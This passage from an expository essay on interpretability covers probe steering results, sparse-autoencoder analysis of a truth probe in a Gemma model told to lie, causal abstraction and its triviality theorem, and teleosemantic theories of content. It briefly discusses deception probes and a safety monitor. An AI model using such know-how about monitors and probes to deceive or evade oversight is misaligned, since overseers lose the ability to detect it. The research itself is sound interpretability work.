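| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.70, 0.65 | 0.53, 0.12 | 0.88, 0.64 | 0.96, 0.52 | 0.75, 0.53 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.77, 0.55 | 0.62, 0.19 | 0.92, 0.46 | 0.98, 0.52 | 0.81, 0.35 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.76, 0.55 | 0.58, 0.12 | 0.85, 0.25 | 0.90, 0.46 | 0.80, 0.12 |

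Random directions of the same length almost never worked. In Llama 3.1 8B, their causality averaged 0.0014, compared with 0.56 for the fitted directions. Causality is a lenient measure, though, because it only requires the new parent to rank above the old one. In a related test on the same model, the new parent ranked first among all the answer choices in just 31% of cases.

The widest gap is in Qwen3 14B, where the directions identified an organism's parent 80% of the time but steered the answer only 12% of the time. Sakata and colleagues conclude that the model encodes this information but makes little use of it. A more cautious reading is that the model makes little use of these particular directions. It answers questions about the same organisms correctly, so some internal state must carry the answer. Causality also depends on how researchers choose the directions. In Llama 3.1 8B, directions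 from an ordinary linear classifier had a causality of 0.35, compared with 0.56 for other directions in the same network.

When steering worked, it sometimes also changed the model's answers about relations that had not been edited. For example, after the researchers changed the parent of Tiberias from Israel to Morocco, the model ranked Northern Africa above Western Asia as the larger region and Africa above Asia as the continent. With Llama 3.1 8B, edits of this kind changed the continent as intended in 63% of cases. A direction that only made the word "Morocco" more likely would not obviously have this effect, so the result is better evidence about the direction's role than the change of country alone.

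### Which components of a probe matter

A probe direction may affect the output through only some of the features it combines. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) analyzed a probe that distinguishes true statements from false ones in Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They instructed the model to lie and asked it whether factual statements were true. Removing the whole probe direction from layer 20 changed the model's answer on 18.1% of the statements, so the direction did influence the output, despite the paper's title.

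To find out which parts were responsible, they used a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that approximates activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, in this case one with 16,384 entries. If entry i has direction dᵢ and strength fᵢ on a given text, the probe's weighted sum is roughly

w·h ≈ Σ fᵢ (w·dᵢ)

Tiwari and colleagues ranked the entries by the size of w·dᵢ, which measures how closely each one aligns with the probe. They then ranked the entries by how much a tiny change in fᵢ would alter the model's preference for "True" over "False". The top 200 in each ranking shared only 22 entries, though chance would have given about two.

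They then removed 16 entries at a time. Removing the entries most aligned with the probe changed 6.1% of answers, compared with 0.8% for random entries. Removing entries near the top of both rankings changed 12.1%, although it disturbed the probe's score less than removing the most aligned entries did. Alignment is a poor guide to what an entry contributes, because an entry can align closely with the probe and still contribute nothing if it is rarely active.

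A fourth selection took this into account by choosing the entries that contributed most to the probe's actual score, fᵢ(w·dᵢ). Removing them changed 17.6% of answers, nearly as many as removing the whole direction, although the selection used no information about the model's output. The study is therefore evidence against interpreting a probe through its weights alone, and mild evidence in favour of the probe itself. *Much Easier Said Than Done* reports a similar pattern in image-recognition networks. The neurons that probes picked out overlapped only weakly with those whose removal affected performance, and a neuron's average activity helped predict how much damage removing it would do.

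Nearly all the changed answers in Gemma went from "True" to "False" (86 of 90 in one test). The model's accuracy fell from 40% to 33%, so the removal did not make it more honest. The results come from a single model and layer, and they show control over this True/False answer, not over deception in general.

### Sensitivity of the training loss

A less direct approach is to measure how strongly a network's prediction error would respond to small changes along a probe's directions. Wang and colleagues do this with a quantity they call Concept Energy. For many positions in a text, they calculate the gradient of the loss, which indicates how the prediction error would change with a tiny change in each activation. They then find the share π of the total squared gradient that lies along the probe's k directions, in a layer with d activations:

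engagement = log₂ [π / (k/d)]

Concept Energy = engagement for the real task − engagement for the control task

Random directions would have an expected share of k/d. For example, in a layer with 1,024 activations, a single random direction would have 1/1,024 of the squared gradient on average. If the probe's direction has 8/1,024, its engagement is 3. If the direction of a control probe, trained on randomly assigned labels, has 2/1,024, its engagement is 1. The Concept Energy is then 2, which means the probe's direction has four times the control's share.

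Wang and colleagues measured Concept Energy at 19 points during the training of two Pythia models, with 410 million and 1 billion parameters, for the same 12 properties they had scored for decodability. During the first 32 training steps, Concept Energy was positive in 55% of measurements in the smaller model and 59% in the larger. From step 64 on, the figures were 87% and 90%. Its first clear peak came before the steepest rise in decodability for 11 of the 12 properties in the smaller model and 9 in the larger.

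This ordering depends on using the peak. When Wang and colleagues instead used the point when half the total Concept Energy had accumulated, that point came first for only 4 properties in each model. A separate test of subject–verb agreement in the smaller model found a longer delay between decodability and behaviour. Decodability of whether the next verb would be singular or plural rose fastest around step 300, but the model's preference for grammatical sentences rose fastest around step 1,400.

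Wang and colleagues state that Concept Energy is not evidence that a model uses a concept. A gradient describes the effect of a tiny change, but removing a direction can be a large change, so a large gradient does not guarantee that removal will have much effect. In the Gemma experiments, removing the 16 dictionary entries with the largest gradients changed only 5.4% of the model's answers. The probe's directions may also contain properties that merely accompany the concept, and the loss may be sensitive to them.

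## When intervention tests are too easy to pass

Patching and removal test whether a single property affects a network's output. Causal abstraction tests a complete hypothesis about how the network reaches its answer. On this account, a network implements an algorithm if swapping the network's internal states between inputs has the same effect as swapping the corresponding variables in the algorithm. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, propose this as a general account of what it takes for a physical system to carry out a computation. The test becomes easier to pass as researchers get more freedom to choose which states correspond to which variables.

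### A two-variable example

Suppose a network receives four texts, each either French (1) or English (0). It must say whether the two pairs are alike, meaning that the texts match in language within both pairs or within neither. One algorithm for this has two intermediate variables:

B₁ = 1 if x₁ = x₂, otherwise 0

B₂ = 1 if x₃ = x₄, otherwise 0

answer = "yes" if B₁ = B₂, otherwise "no"

A small network, simplified from one that Geiger and colleagues built by hand, has four hidden neurons:

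H₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), H₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁), H₃ = max(0, x₃ − x₄), H₄ = max(0, x₄ − x₃)

The network outputs the absolute difference between H₁ + H₂ and H₃ + H₄, and an output of 0 counts as "yes". The hypothesis is that H₁ and H₂ together carry B₁, which is 1 when they are equal, and that H₃ and H₄ carry B₂ in the same way. To test this, a researcher runs the network on a base input and a source input, then copies H₁ and H₂ from the source run into the base run.

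| Run | Texts | B₁, B₂ | H₁ to H₄ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 0 | no |
| Source | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 0 | no |
| Base with B₁ from the source | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 1, 1, 0 | yes |

The network answers "no" in both ordinary runs, but after the swap it answers "yes", as the algorithm predicts. Interchange-intervention accuracy is the percentage of such swaps in which the network gives the answer that the algorithm predicts. If the researcher had assigned B₁ to H₁ alone, this swap would have left the answer at "no" and counted as a failure.

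Trained networks rarely keep each variable in its own neurons. Geiger and colleagues report that an earlier search of a network trained on a similar task found no groups of neurons carrying the two variables, but that rotating a layer's activations revealed them. Distributed alignment search looks for such a rotation automatically. It trains an invertible map φ that gives the activations new coordinates, swaps the coordinates assigned to a variable, and converts the result back with φ⁻¹. Training adjusts φ to make the network's answers match the algorithm's as often as possible. If φ is a rotation and the variable has one coordinate, this is patching along a single direction.

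### Matching a network to any algorithm

The definition of causal abstraction does not require φ to be a rotation, or even linear. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without such a restriction, a network that solves a task can pass the swap test for every algorithm that solves it. Their theorem has five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, as texts can.
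- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer. Sutter and colleagues prove this for transformers with random weights, and Nikolaou and colleagues' theorem makes it plausible for trained ones.
- For each possible answer, every layer has some activations that would lead the network to give it.
- The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
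- The network solves the task.

The proof first constructs φ so that no two activation states share a value in any coordinate. This is possible because there are at most as many states as texts. Any one coordinate then identifies the whole input, and with it the value of any variable. Swapping a coordinate between two different states creates a combination that no text produces. The definition does not restrict which activations φ⁻¹ assigns to this combination, so the proof then chooses activations that make the network give the answer the algorithm predicts. In effect, φ⁻¹ is a table of correct answers for every swap, and the rest of the network only has to output them.

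Sutter and colleagues also trained maps of this kind, using small invertible networks as φ. On a task like the one above, but with lists of numbers instead of texts, linear maps fitted the two-variable algorithm much less well in the third layer than in the first two, while non-linear maps fitted it almost perfectly in all three. With the most complex maps, even a network with random weights scored over 80%, compared with about 50% for guessing.

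The results for language models were more extreme. In one task, the model reads a sentence in which Juana and Kristi are introduced and Kristi then gives something to someone, and it has to supply "Juana" as the recipient. The algorithm has one variable, which records whether the giver is the first or the second person named. The two smallest of the four Pythia models tested never learned the task. Yet with random weights, models of all four sizes matched the algorithm perfectly. These untrained models cannot do the task, so the algorithm cannot be an explanation of how they do it.

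Some maps could not be learned in practice. An algorithm that stored the first list of numbers scored about 50% with every type of map. A non-linear map could fit it only when trained on 1,000 examples and tested on the same ones. The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that training will find it or that it will work on new inputs.

Sutter and colleagues call the resulting problem the non-linear representation dilemma. Researchers who allow only linear maps assume that the network encodes information linearly, but if they allow any map, the test can no longer distinguish one algorithm from another.

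### The rock and the automaton

The philosopher Hilary Putnam raised a similar problem in 1988, arguing that a rock implements every finite automaton, an abstract machine that moves between a fixed number of states. Suppose the automaton alternates between states A and B, and the rock passes through four slightly different physical states, s₁ to s₄. If A means "s₁ or s₃" and B means "s₂ or s₄", the rock goes through A, B, A, B, as the automaton does. The same method works for any other sequence.

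David Chalmers replied in 1996 that implementing a computation requires a mapping that also holds in counterfactual cases. Putnam's mapping covers only the states the rock actually passed through, not those it would have passed through from a different starting point. Chalmers also required the machine's state to have several components, each realised by its own part of the physical system, with matching causal relations between the parts.

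This reply rules out Putnam's mapping but is less effective against Sutter and colleagues' theorem. Each swap is already a counterfactual test of what the network would answer if one variable had a different value, and the constructed φ passes every such test. φ also gives each variable its own coordinate. Geiger and colleagues therefore call the theorem an even stronger triviality argument than the earlier ones. The theorem is weaker in one respect, because the network must already give the right answers, whereas the rock need not do anything in particular.

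A defender of Chalmers could object that the coordinates of a contrived φ are not genuine parts of the network. But if only separate groups of neurons counted as parts, the rotated variables found in trained networks would not count either. The objection therefore needs a principle that accepts rotations and rejects lookup tables, which the requirement of causal structure does not supply. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the related point that agreement under interventions does not establish where in the network each variable is represented.

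Geiger and colleagues accept that, in a minimal sense, a network implements every algorithm that some φ matches to it, but they deny that every such match explains the network's behaviour. They think a good explanation should also predict what the network will do in cases nobody has observed yet.

### Patching through a dormant pathway

Linear maps can mislead too. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that patching along a direction can change the output as predicted by activating a pathway that is normally inactive. Their simplest example is a network that copies its input x. Its three hidden activations are (x, 0, x), and its output is

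0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃ = x

The first activation varies with the input but never affects the output, while the second could affect the output but is 0 for every input. Patching along the direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2 from an input of 5 into an input of 1 changes the activations from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), so the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This is exactly the output for an input of 5, even though the patch did not change the third activation, through which the network normally transmits x.

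Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search to find a direction in an MLP layer of GPT-2 that seemed to encode the order of the names in a sentence. Earlier work had found that this layer contributed almost nothing to the task. They call such results illusions, but they do not reject the method altogether. In the residual stream, they found a direction for the same property, and further tests confirmed that direction.

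In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" and question the test behind it. The test removes the part of a direction that the next weights map to zero and patches along what remains. If the effect becomes much smaller, the direction counts as illusory. Wu and colleagues applied the test to (0, 0, 1), the direction that Makelov and colleagues consider genuine in the copying network. It failed the test, because the output was 1.8 instead of 5.

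That figure depends on leaving the remaining part at its reduced length. Rescaling it to length 1, as Wu and colleagues report the original code does, makes the output 5 again. But rescaling also gives 5 for the suspicious direction, so the test does not distinguish the two directions in this network with or without it. Wu and colleagues' experimental objection is stronger. The directions in GPT-2's MLP layers had an interchange-intervention accuracy of at most 4.2%, although the model solves 91.6% of the problems. Wu and colleagues interpret this as a failure to find any relevant structure.

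The remaining disagreement is partly about what counts as use. In the copying network, patching along (1, 1, 0)/√2 raises the output by 4, along (1, −1, 0)/√2 lowers it by 4, and along (0, 0, 1) raises it by 4, so the network can be described as computing x − x + x. Wu and colleagues regard this as a fact about the network's distributed representations. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge the description but find it implausible that so many MLP layers contain pairs of representations that cancel out. The claim that a network uses its information about French is mainly about what happens on ordinary text, where the second activation is always 0. A patch that raises this activation to 2 is therefore evidence of what the network could do, but not of how it normally works.

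Training the direction can also exaggerate its effect. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) compared learned directions with copying the entire state at the same place. In a small Qwen model judging film reviews, a learned direction just before the output moved the answer three times as far as the whole state did. They prove that the effects of perpendicular parts approximately add up to the effect of the whole, so one part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest pushes the output in the opposite direction. Across fourteen models, most of the excess disappeared when they trained the direction to match the whole state's effect instead of making its effect as large as possible. Copying the whole state is a useful reference, but comparing against it would not reveal the suspicious direction in the copying network, because that direction's effect equals the whole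 state's.

### Restricting the map

The most common fix is to allow only linear maps, which cannot store a separate answer for every swap. Sutter and colleagues tested this on small networks, each trained to use one of two known algorithms. One algorithm computes "P and Q" and "Q and R", then checks whether either is true. The other computes Q and "P or R", then checks whether both are true. The two always give the same answer. With linear maps, the algorithm that a network had learned scored almost 100% in the relevant layer, while the alternative scored about 75% in one experiment and 65% in the other. With non-linear maps, the difference almost disappeared.

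This is good evidence that linear maps can identify the right algorithm, but training had placed the variables in separate groups of neurons, where a linear map could easily find them. Restricting the test to linear maps is principled for variables that a single neuron or attention head reads, since both start from weighted sums. The restriction is mainly a convenience for variables that a whole layer reads, which may lie on a circle or have some other shape. A test that assumes linear encoding also can't establish that networks encode everything linearly.

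Testing on new cases is better justified, because a claim about an algorithm implies predictions about inputs that weren't used to fit the map. Geiger and colleagues give the example of a child who can tell whether two pairs of faces or shapes are alike in the same way. If the child really compares the pairs, the ability should extend to pairs of arrows. When Sutter and colleagues fitted the map on some names and tested it on others, the untrained Pythia model no longer matched the algorithm, even with complex maps. The trained model still matched it perfectly with a non-linear map and fairly well with a linear one.

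But the new cases have to differ systematically from the old ones. Untrained networks and the wrong algorithm also scored highly on held-out swaps, but those swaps resembled the ones used to train the map. A flexible map can learn to do part of the task itself and generalise to similar inputs.

Researchers can also penalise complex maps, much as Voita and Titov's description length penalises complex probes. In the largest Pythia model tested, an eight-layer map matched the algorithm almost perfectly throughout training. Simpler maps succeeded only as training progressed, and linear maps came close only at the end. Researchers can therefore learn from how complex a map must be to match the algorithm, even when the best score is uninformative.

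Geiger and colleagues suggest preferring simple algorithms because they tend to predict new behaviour well and because learning systems seem biased towards compressible solutions. The philosopher Tyler Millhouse likewise makes simplicity a criterion for physical computation. But Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much extra accuracy justifies a given increase in complexity, and the number of layers in φ is only one possible measure of complexity. Fitting the same type of map to an untrained network avoids this decision. A large difference between the trained and untrained networks' scores would show that training mattered, but not which of several equivalent algorithms the network had learned.

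## Finding the consumer and what it uses the state for

Interventions can show that a network depends on a state, and causal abstraction can place that state within an algorithm, but neither shows what the state represents. The French neuron in Pythia could still mean "this text is French" or "this word is associated with France". Many philosophers think that which content a state has depends on its function, roughly what evolution, learning or design put it there to do. This approach is called teleosemantics.

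### From carrying information to having a function

A simpler theory appeals only to causes, and says that a state means that an F is present if all Fs, and only Fs, cause it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004), Joan sees a small fox and takes it for a cat. Since a small fox can also cause her state, the theory implies that the state means "a cat or a small fox is present", which is true, so she has made no mistake. Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem, because every apparent error adds another "or" to the content.

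The French neuron raises the same problem. Its content would be "French text or a French name", since both activate it, and it could never be wrong about either. Probing doesn't solve this, because a probe's accuracy also reflects only which texts go with which activations. Landau and Keren make this objection to studies that compare the activations of different models and conclude that the models represent the same reality.

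Fred Dretske's first theory, from 1981, ruled out error by definition. A state R indicates a condition C, in his sense, only if C obtains and

P(C | R) = 1

given suitable background conditions. In 1986 he proposed that R represents C if it has the *function* of indicating C. A fuel gauge has the function of indicating how much fuel is in the tank, and it keeps that function when the needle sticks at "full". It then misrepresents the amount of fuel.

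Dretske saw that appealing to functions does not always settle what a state represents. Some ocean bacteria contain tiny magnets that respond to magnetic north and so steer them down into the low-oxygen sediment that suits them. Someone holding a bar magnet nearby can steer them upward instead, which kills them. The bacteria are in error if the function of the magnets is to indicate oxygen-free sediment, but not if it is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field. Evolution favoured both functions, since the magnets track the sediment by tracking the field. Dretske's solution was to require that a creature be able to learn new ways of detecting the same thing, so that the content could not be a fixed list of cues. Philosophers disagree about whether this works, and it seems to deny content to innate perception.

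### Millikan's producers and consumers

Ruth Millikan's theory puts more weight on what happens after a state arises. Every representation, on her account, stands between a producer, which makes it, and a consumer, which responds to it. Evolution or learning has fitted the two to work together. Artiga, in *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, condenses the theory into a set of definitions. Slightly simplified, R represents S if:

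1. the producer has the function of helping the consumer by producing R when S obtains;
2. the consumer has the function of bringing about some effect E; and
3. S belongs in the least detailed explanation of how such consumers succeeded in performing that function in the past.

Artiga applies this to the red-backed salamander, which can detect the odours of its predators, especially garter snakes. The detector, which is the producer, generates an internal signal, and a second mechanism, the consumer, responds by reducing the search for food. A salamander that searches less gets fewer meals and chances to mate, so the response was worthwhile only when a predator was near. The signal therefore means that a predator is near. If a biologist adds snake odour to a tank that contains no snake, the signal is wrong, even though the detector has responded to the odour as it always does.

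A signal's content can be fixed by a condition that is usually absent when the signal occurs. Papineau (2016), in *Teleosemantics*, imagines that vervet monkeys give their eagle call mostly at clouds and aeroplanes, and that monkeys who hear it look up. The call would still mean "eagle", because looking up helped only when there was an eagle, and a needless glance does far less harm than a missed eagle. A probe trained to predict eagles from such calls would do badly, although the calls are about eagles. The strength of a correlation therefore doesn't settle whether a signal has a content.

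Millikan's theory also covers whole systems of representations. A honeybee's waggle dance varies in length and direction, and the bees that follow it vary their flight accordingly. They find nectar when the dance corresponds to the nectar's location by a fixed rule, and this rule gives content even to a dance no bee has performed before. Distance along a direction in a network could work the same way, with larger values standing for a higher probability that the text is French.

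### Functions from learning

In the theory Nicholas Shea set out in a 2018 book, an outcome can become a function because natural selection favoured it, because it helped an individual system to persist, because feedback reinforced it during learning, or because someone deliberately designed the system to produce it. Suppose a rat learns to press a lever after a tone because pressing then brings food. The state that the tone causes in the rat now has the function of guiding it when food is available, although none of the rat's ancestors heard the tone.

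Shea also requires that the system achieve the outcome robustly, across different inputs and conditions, and that it do so through internal components that stand in a usable relation to the environment. This relation may be a correlation or a structural correspondence, in which relations between internal states mirror relations between things in the world, as distances on a map mirror distances on the ground.

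Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, divides the question of whether a system exploits a structural correspondence into two. The first is whether later processing is sensitive to the internal structure. The colours of neurons might happen to mirror something in the environment, but nothing in the brain responds to those colours. The second is whether the system succeeds because the structure matches a particular thing. A frog's brain might be sensitive to distances between its activity patterns, and those distances might by chance match distances between asteroids, but the asteroids would not explain how the frog catches flies. Patching and removal address the first question, while the second requires theories of function.

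Unlike Millikan, Shea does not require a clean division into producers and consumers. This makes his theory easier to apply to transformers, in which nearly every layer both uses what earlier layers have added and adds something for later ones.

### Consumers inside a transformer

Any later component that responds to a direction is a candidate consumer of it, whether an MLP neuron, an attention head that copies the direction or uses it to determine where to attend, or the unembedding. A researcher can look for components whose weights pick up the direction, then patch the direction in the input to one component at a time and observe the output. The weights alone are not enough because a component may have suitable weights and still be inactive on ordinary text.

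In a study by Merullo and colleagues (2024) that Williams describes, language models answered questions about capital cities. Partway through processing, the activations would have produced the answer "Poland", but particular layers then added a vector that changed it to "Warsaw". Adding the same vector in other prompts turned "China" into "Beijing" and "Somalia" into "Mogadishu", though it had no effect in 37% of cases. Later processing evidently responds to this vector, but the vector's content seems closer to an instruction ("give the capital") than to a description. Millikan allows for states that both describe and instruct. As Artiga explains, a hen's food call informs her chicks that there is food and directs them to come and eat it. A French direction might similarly combine "this text is French" with "raise the scores of French words".

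To apply Millikan's third condition, we need to know what made the consumer's response successful during training. Suppose the French state has strength s, and a connection with weight v adds v × s to the score of "canapé". After each training example, the simplest form of gradient descent changes v by

η × s × (1 − P) if "canapé" comes next

−η × s × P if another token comes next

where P is the probability that the network gave to "canapé" and η is a small step size. If the state is inactive (s = 0), v does not change. If the state is active, v grows when "canapé" follows and shrinks when it does not. A large positive v at the end of training is therefore usually there because "canapé" followed the active state more often than the network had predicted. Gradient descent also adjusts the earlier layers, so that the state becomes more active on texts where this would have improved the prediction.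 Training thus fits the producer and the consumer to each other, much as Millikan requires.

*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) ties the function of a set of weights to how it helps to minimise the training loss, the measure of prediction error. That is too general to distinguish one content from another, because every useful weight helps to reduce the loss. Papineau suggests specifying functions more narrowly, as we do for organs. All organs contribute to survival, but the heart's specific function is its most immediate contribution, pumping blood. By the same reasoning, the specific function of the connection above is to raise the score of "canapé", and reducing the loss corresponds to survival.

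If every consumer of the French state raises the scores of French words, they succeed when the next token is French. On Millikan's theory, the state would then mean "a French word comes next", not "this text is French". But the state may have other consumers. "Coin" means "corner" in French, and some middle layer might use the French state to add information about corners instead of money. This step succeeds only if "coin" is a French word here, whatever token comes next. Papineau's theory explicitly allows for consumers that produce further representations. In vision, for instance, an edge detector represents edges because the next stage uses its output to construct representations of objects.

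The content of the French direction therefore depends on what its consumers do, which probing does not reveal. The more varied their tasks, the more likely the language of the text explains their successes better than the next token does. Texts on which these two candidates differ would be especially informative, such as a French sentence that is about to quote someone in English.

### The world, the text or the next token

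The language of a text is a property of the network's own input, so a network trained only on text can respond to it directly. Contents about the outside world, such as the latitude of Lyon or the native language of a writer, are harder to explain. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone hears about it for a while. A language model continues to answer "Warsaw". That answer is now wrong if the model's task is to name the capital, but still right if its task is to predict what people write.

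Williams uses the model's training to decide which task it has. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token, and a false sentence counts as much as a true one. Many companies then apply reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate answers for qualities such as honesty and the model learns to produce answers that would rate highly. Williams argues that this second stage can give a model the task of answering truthfully, because the truth of an answer helps to explain why training reinforced it. Coelho Mollo and Millière reach a similar conclusion in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023). They distinguish a model's proximate function of predicting tokens from ultimate functions that involve the world, such as describing it accurately. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) also finds it hard to identify a function that involves the world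 in pre-training alone.

The argument from human feedback has a weakness, which is that training directly reinforces the rater's approval. A rater who has not heard about Kraków will still reward "Warsaw". Williams could reply that raters approve of answers largely because they are true, just as frogs evolved to snap at small black things because these were usually flies. But a false answer that convinces the rater earns the full reward, whereas a pellet that looks like a fly does not nourish the frog. The case for truth is stronger when the reward does not depend on anyone's opinion, for example when it comes from running a program the model has written.

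Coelho Mollo and Millière also suggest that a prompt can give a model a temporary function. For example, a prompt that pairs colour names with their numerical codes sets a standard for the next answer, and that standard depends on the colours themselves. They regard this as genuine learning because some research finds it equivalent to a form of gradient descent. Prompting is a less convincing source of functions than training, since the model's parameters do not change and no outcome has yet reinforced anything.

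Even when we know the model's task, that does not settle what its internal states represent. Williams points out that a model with only pre-training might represent the true capitals as an intermediate step, then depart from them when it continues a text by someone who is bad at geography. It might equally well rely on which words tend to occur together. To find out, he proposes adjusting the activations to fit either the real relations or the word statistics more closely, and comparing the effects on the model's success. The real relations and the word statistics differ in some cases, since people probably mention Australia together with Sydney more often than with its capital.

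The nearest experiment that Williams discusses is by Chen and colleagues (2023), who used probes for latitude and longitude to move two language models' activations for a city closer to or further from its true coordinates. Moving them further away made the models much worse at naming the city's country, and moving them closer helped slightly. This is good evidence that the models use something along the probes' directions. But the experiment included no comparison with word statistics, and it counted true answers as successes although the models had only been pre-trained. So it leaves open whether the states are about places or about the words that accompany their names.

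### An outside probe and a built-in one

A probe that a researcher fits after training plays no part in this history. The researcher is the consumer of its score, and the score is wrong when it classifies a passage of Occitan as French. But this content belongs to the score, not to the activations from which the probe calculates it. Anyone who follows the decoder's dictum and treats successful decoding as evidence that the system itself represents something overlooks this difference.

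*Representation and unexploited content* objects that a representation can have content its system cannot currently exploit, and that teleosemantics cannot allow for this. If that is right, a decodable direction might be about French before any component uses it. Millikan can accommodate part of the objection, since her mapping rules give content to dances that no bee has yet followed. But this works only because bees already respond to other dances in the same system. A direction that no component has ever used does not belong to any such system, so anyone who thinks it has content needs a different theory of where that content comes from.

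Suppose a company builds the French probe into its customer service. Whenever the score is positive, the software transfers the conversation to French-speaking staff. The service now contains a consumer of the score, and the transfer serves its purpose only if the customer writes French. If design can supply functions, as Shea allows, the score means "this customer writes French" even when nobody looks at it. The service makes a mistake if it transfers a customer who writes in Catalan.

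This arrangement does not give the language model a consumer. The model's parameters stay the same, none of its layers takes in the score, and it would assign the same probabilities to the same text if the company removed the transfer software. A safety monitor that stops a conversation when a deception probe gives a high score does not give the model a consumer either. The service as a whole, including the monitor, may represent deception, but its success does not show that the model itself uses a state with that content.

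It is less clear whether the model's activations, as opposed to the score, acquire content within the larger service. On Millikan's theory they do not, because training did not fit the model's layers to cooperate with the transfer software. *A Consumer-Based Teleosemantics for Animal Signals* (2022) rejects the cooperation requirement, because many animal signals don't involve cooperation, and argues that consumers alone determine whether something is a representation and what it means. On that view, the activations might represent French for the service, but they would still not represent it for the model, because the only new consumer is outside the model.

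Further training could change this. If engineers feed the score back into the model and train it on the result, its later layers may learn to use the score, which would give the model a consumer of its own. If they instead train the model to make the transfers more accurate, its early layers acquire the function of supplying the transfer software with the right activations. The model then becomes a cooperating producer, but the consumer is still outside the model.

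### Swampman and the missing history

In 1987, Donald Davidson described a case that is a problem for any theory that derives content from history. By chance, particles in a swamp come together to form an exact physical copy of him. This "Swampman" talks as Davidson would, and Davidson's friends notice no difference. But neither evolution nor learning has given any part of Swampman a function, so on Millikan's theory his thoughts are about nothing. Many people find this very hard to believe.

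The equivalent for a language model would be a random number generator that happened to produce all the parameters of Llama-3.1-8B. Every probe and intervention would give the same result on both networks, but only the trained one would have states with content. An ordinary copy of the model differs from the randomly generated one because its parameters have their values as a result of the original training.

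Millikan and Karen Neander reply that intuitions about Swampman are no better a guide to the nature of thought than intuitions about water were to its nature before anyone knew that it is H₂O. Papineau takes teleosemantics to be a claim about what content is in the actual world, so he thinks a merely possible being cannot refute it. According to Landau and Keren, Shea accepts that Swampman has no settled contents at first, but thinks that he would acquire them as he interacted with his environment and learned from feedback. A deployed network with fixed parameters cannot learn this way. On Shea's theory, it might still acquire functions if people kept running it because its predictions were good, since he also counts contributing to a system's persistence as a source of functions.

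Other philosophers define function without appealing to history. Bence Nanay, for example, ties a trait's function to what would contribute to the organism's fitness, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports heavy criticism of his account. The dependence on history is less of a practical problem for real networks than for animals, because researchers can save copies of a model throughout training, as Pythia's developers did, and examine when a connection grew and on which texts. Biologists usually have to infer the equivalent facts about frogs.

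### Rival contents for the same state

Teleosemanticists can agree on a state's history and still disagree about its content. Frogs snap at small, dark, moving objects, which are usually flies and usually nutritious. On Millikan's theory, the frog's visual state means that there is frog food, because food made snapping worthwhile. On Neander's, it means that there is something small, dark and moving. She argues that evolution can only have favoured responses that the visual system was capable of, and the system does not respond to nutritional value.

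This disagreement affects whether the French state is about the text or the next token. On Neander's theory, a state's content must be something that can cause the state. The next token comes too late to do that, so the content can't be "a French word comes next", though it could be on Millikan's theory. To choose between nearer and more distant causes, Neander says that if evolution favoured responding to one thing only as a means of responding to another, the content is the second thing. By the same rule, the content would be "this text is French" rather than "this text contains *le* and *est*" if training favoured the response to these words only because they are signs of French. Neander intended her theory for perception, so extending it to a language model is speculative, but the response of early layers to the text is a fairly close parallel to perception.

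Paul Pietroski invented a species to show how odd consumer-based contents can be. The kimu enjoy the sight of red, which leads them to climb a hill every morning, where they happen to be safe from predators called snorf. Only the safety explains why evolution favoured the trait, so on Millikan's theory their state means that there are no snorf that way. Yet a kimu might never have seen a snorf, and would walk into a crowd of them to reach a red flag. Millikan accepts the result and argues that what a state represents need not be what causes it. Others, including Dennett, think that simple states have no single correct content. The candidate contents agree on most French text, so indeterminacy matters mainly when a researcher wants to count errors in the remaining cases.

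### Whether the conditions are too liberal

In a neural network, nearly every activation that a later layer uses has a producer and a consumer that training has fitted to each other. If this is enough for representation, the network represents a vast number of things, most of which have no name. Tyler Burge raises the same objection about simple organisms. He argues that theories like Millikan's attribute representations even to bacteria and plants, where talk of representation explains nothing. For example, the brain releases the hormone vasopressin when the blood becomes too concentrated, and the kidneys respond by retaining water. Calling the hormone a message that the blood is too concentrated adds nothing to this account.

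Artiga and Shea accept many simple representations. Others prefer stricter conditions, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two. Peter Schulte requires that sensory systems recognise the same thing despite variation in the stimulus, as vision recognises a shape from different angles. A French state would arguably meet a similar condition if it became active on French sentences that had no words in common. Patrick Butlin instead requires an "active" consumer, in which one process generates the behaviour and a different one coordinates it with the circumstances. A single neuron that raises the scores of French words whenever the French state is active does not meet this condition. But a chatbot can also write French in reply to an English request, so its ability to produce French does not depend on detecting French in the text. That suggests two separate processes, although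 researchers would have to identify them to be sure.

### Gradient descent as a source of functions

In natural selection, variants compete and some leave more descendants than others. Gradient descent calculates which small change to each parameter would reduce the error, then makes that change, with no competition between variants. If functions require selection among competing variants, gradient descent cannot produce them.

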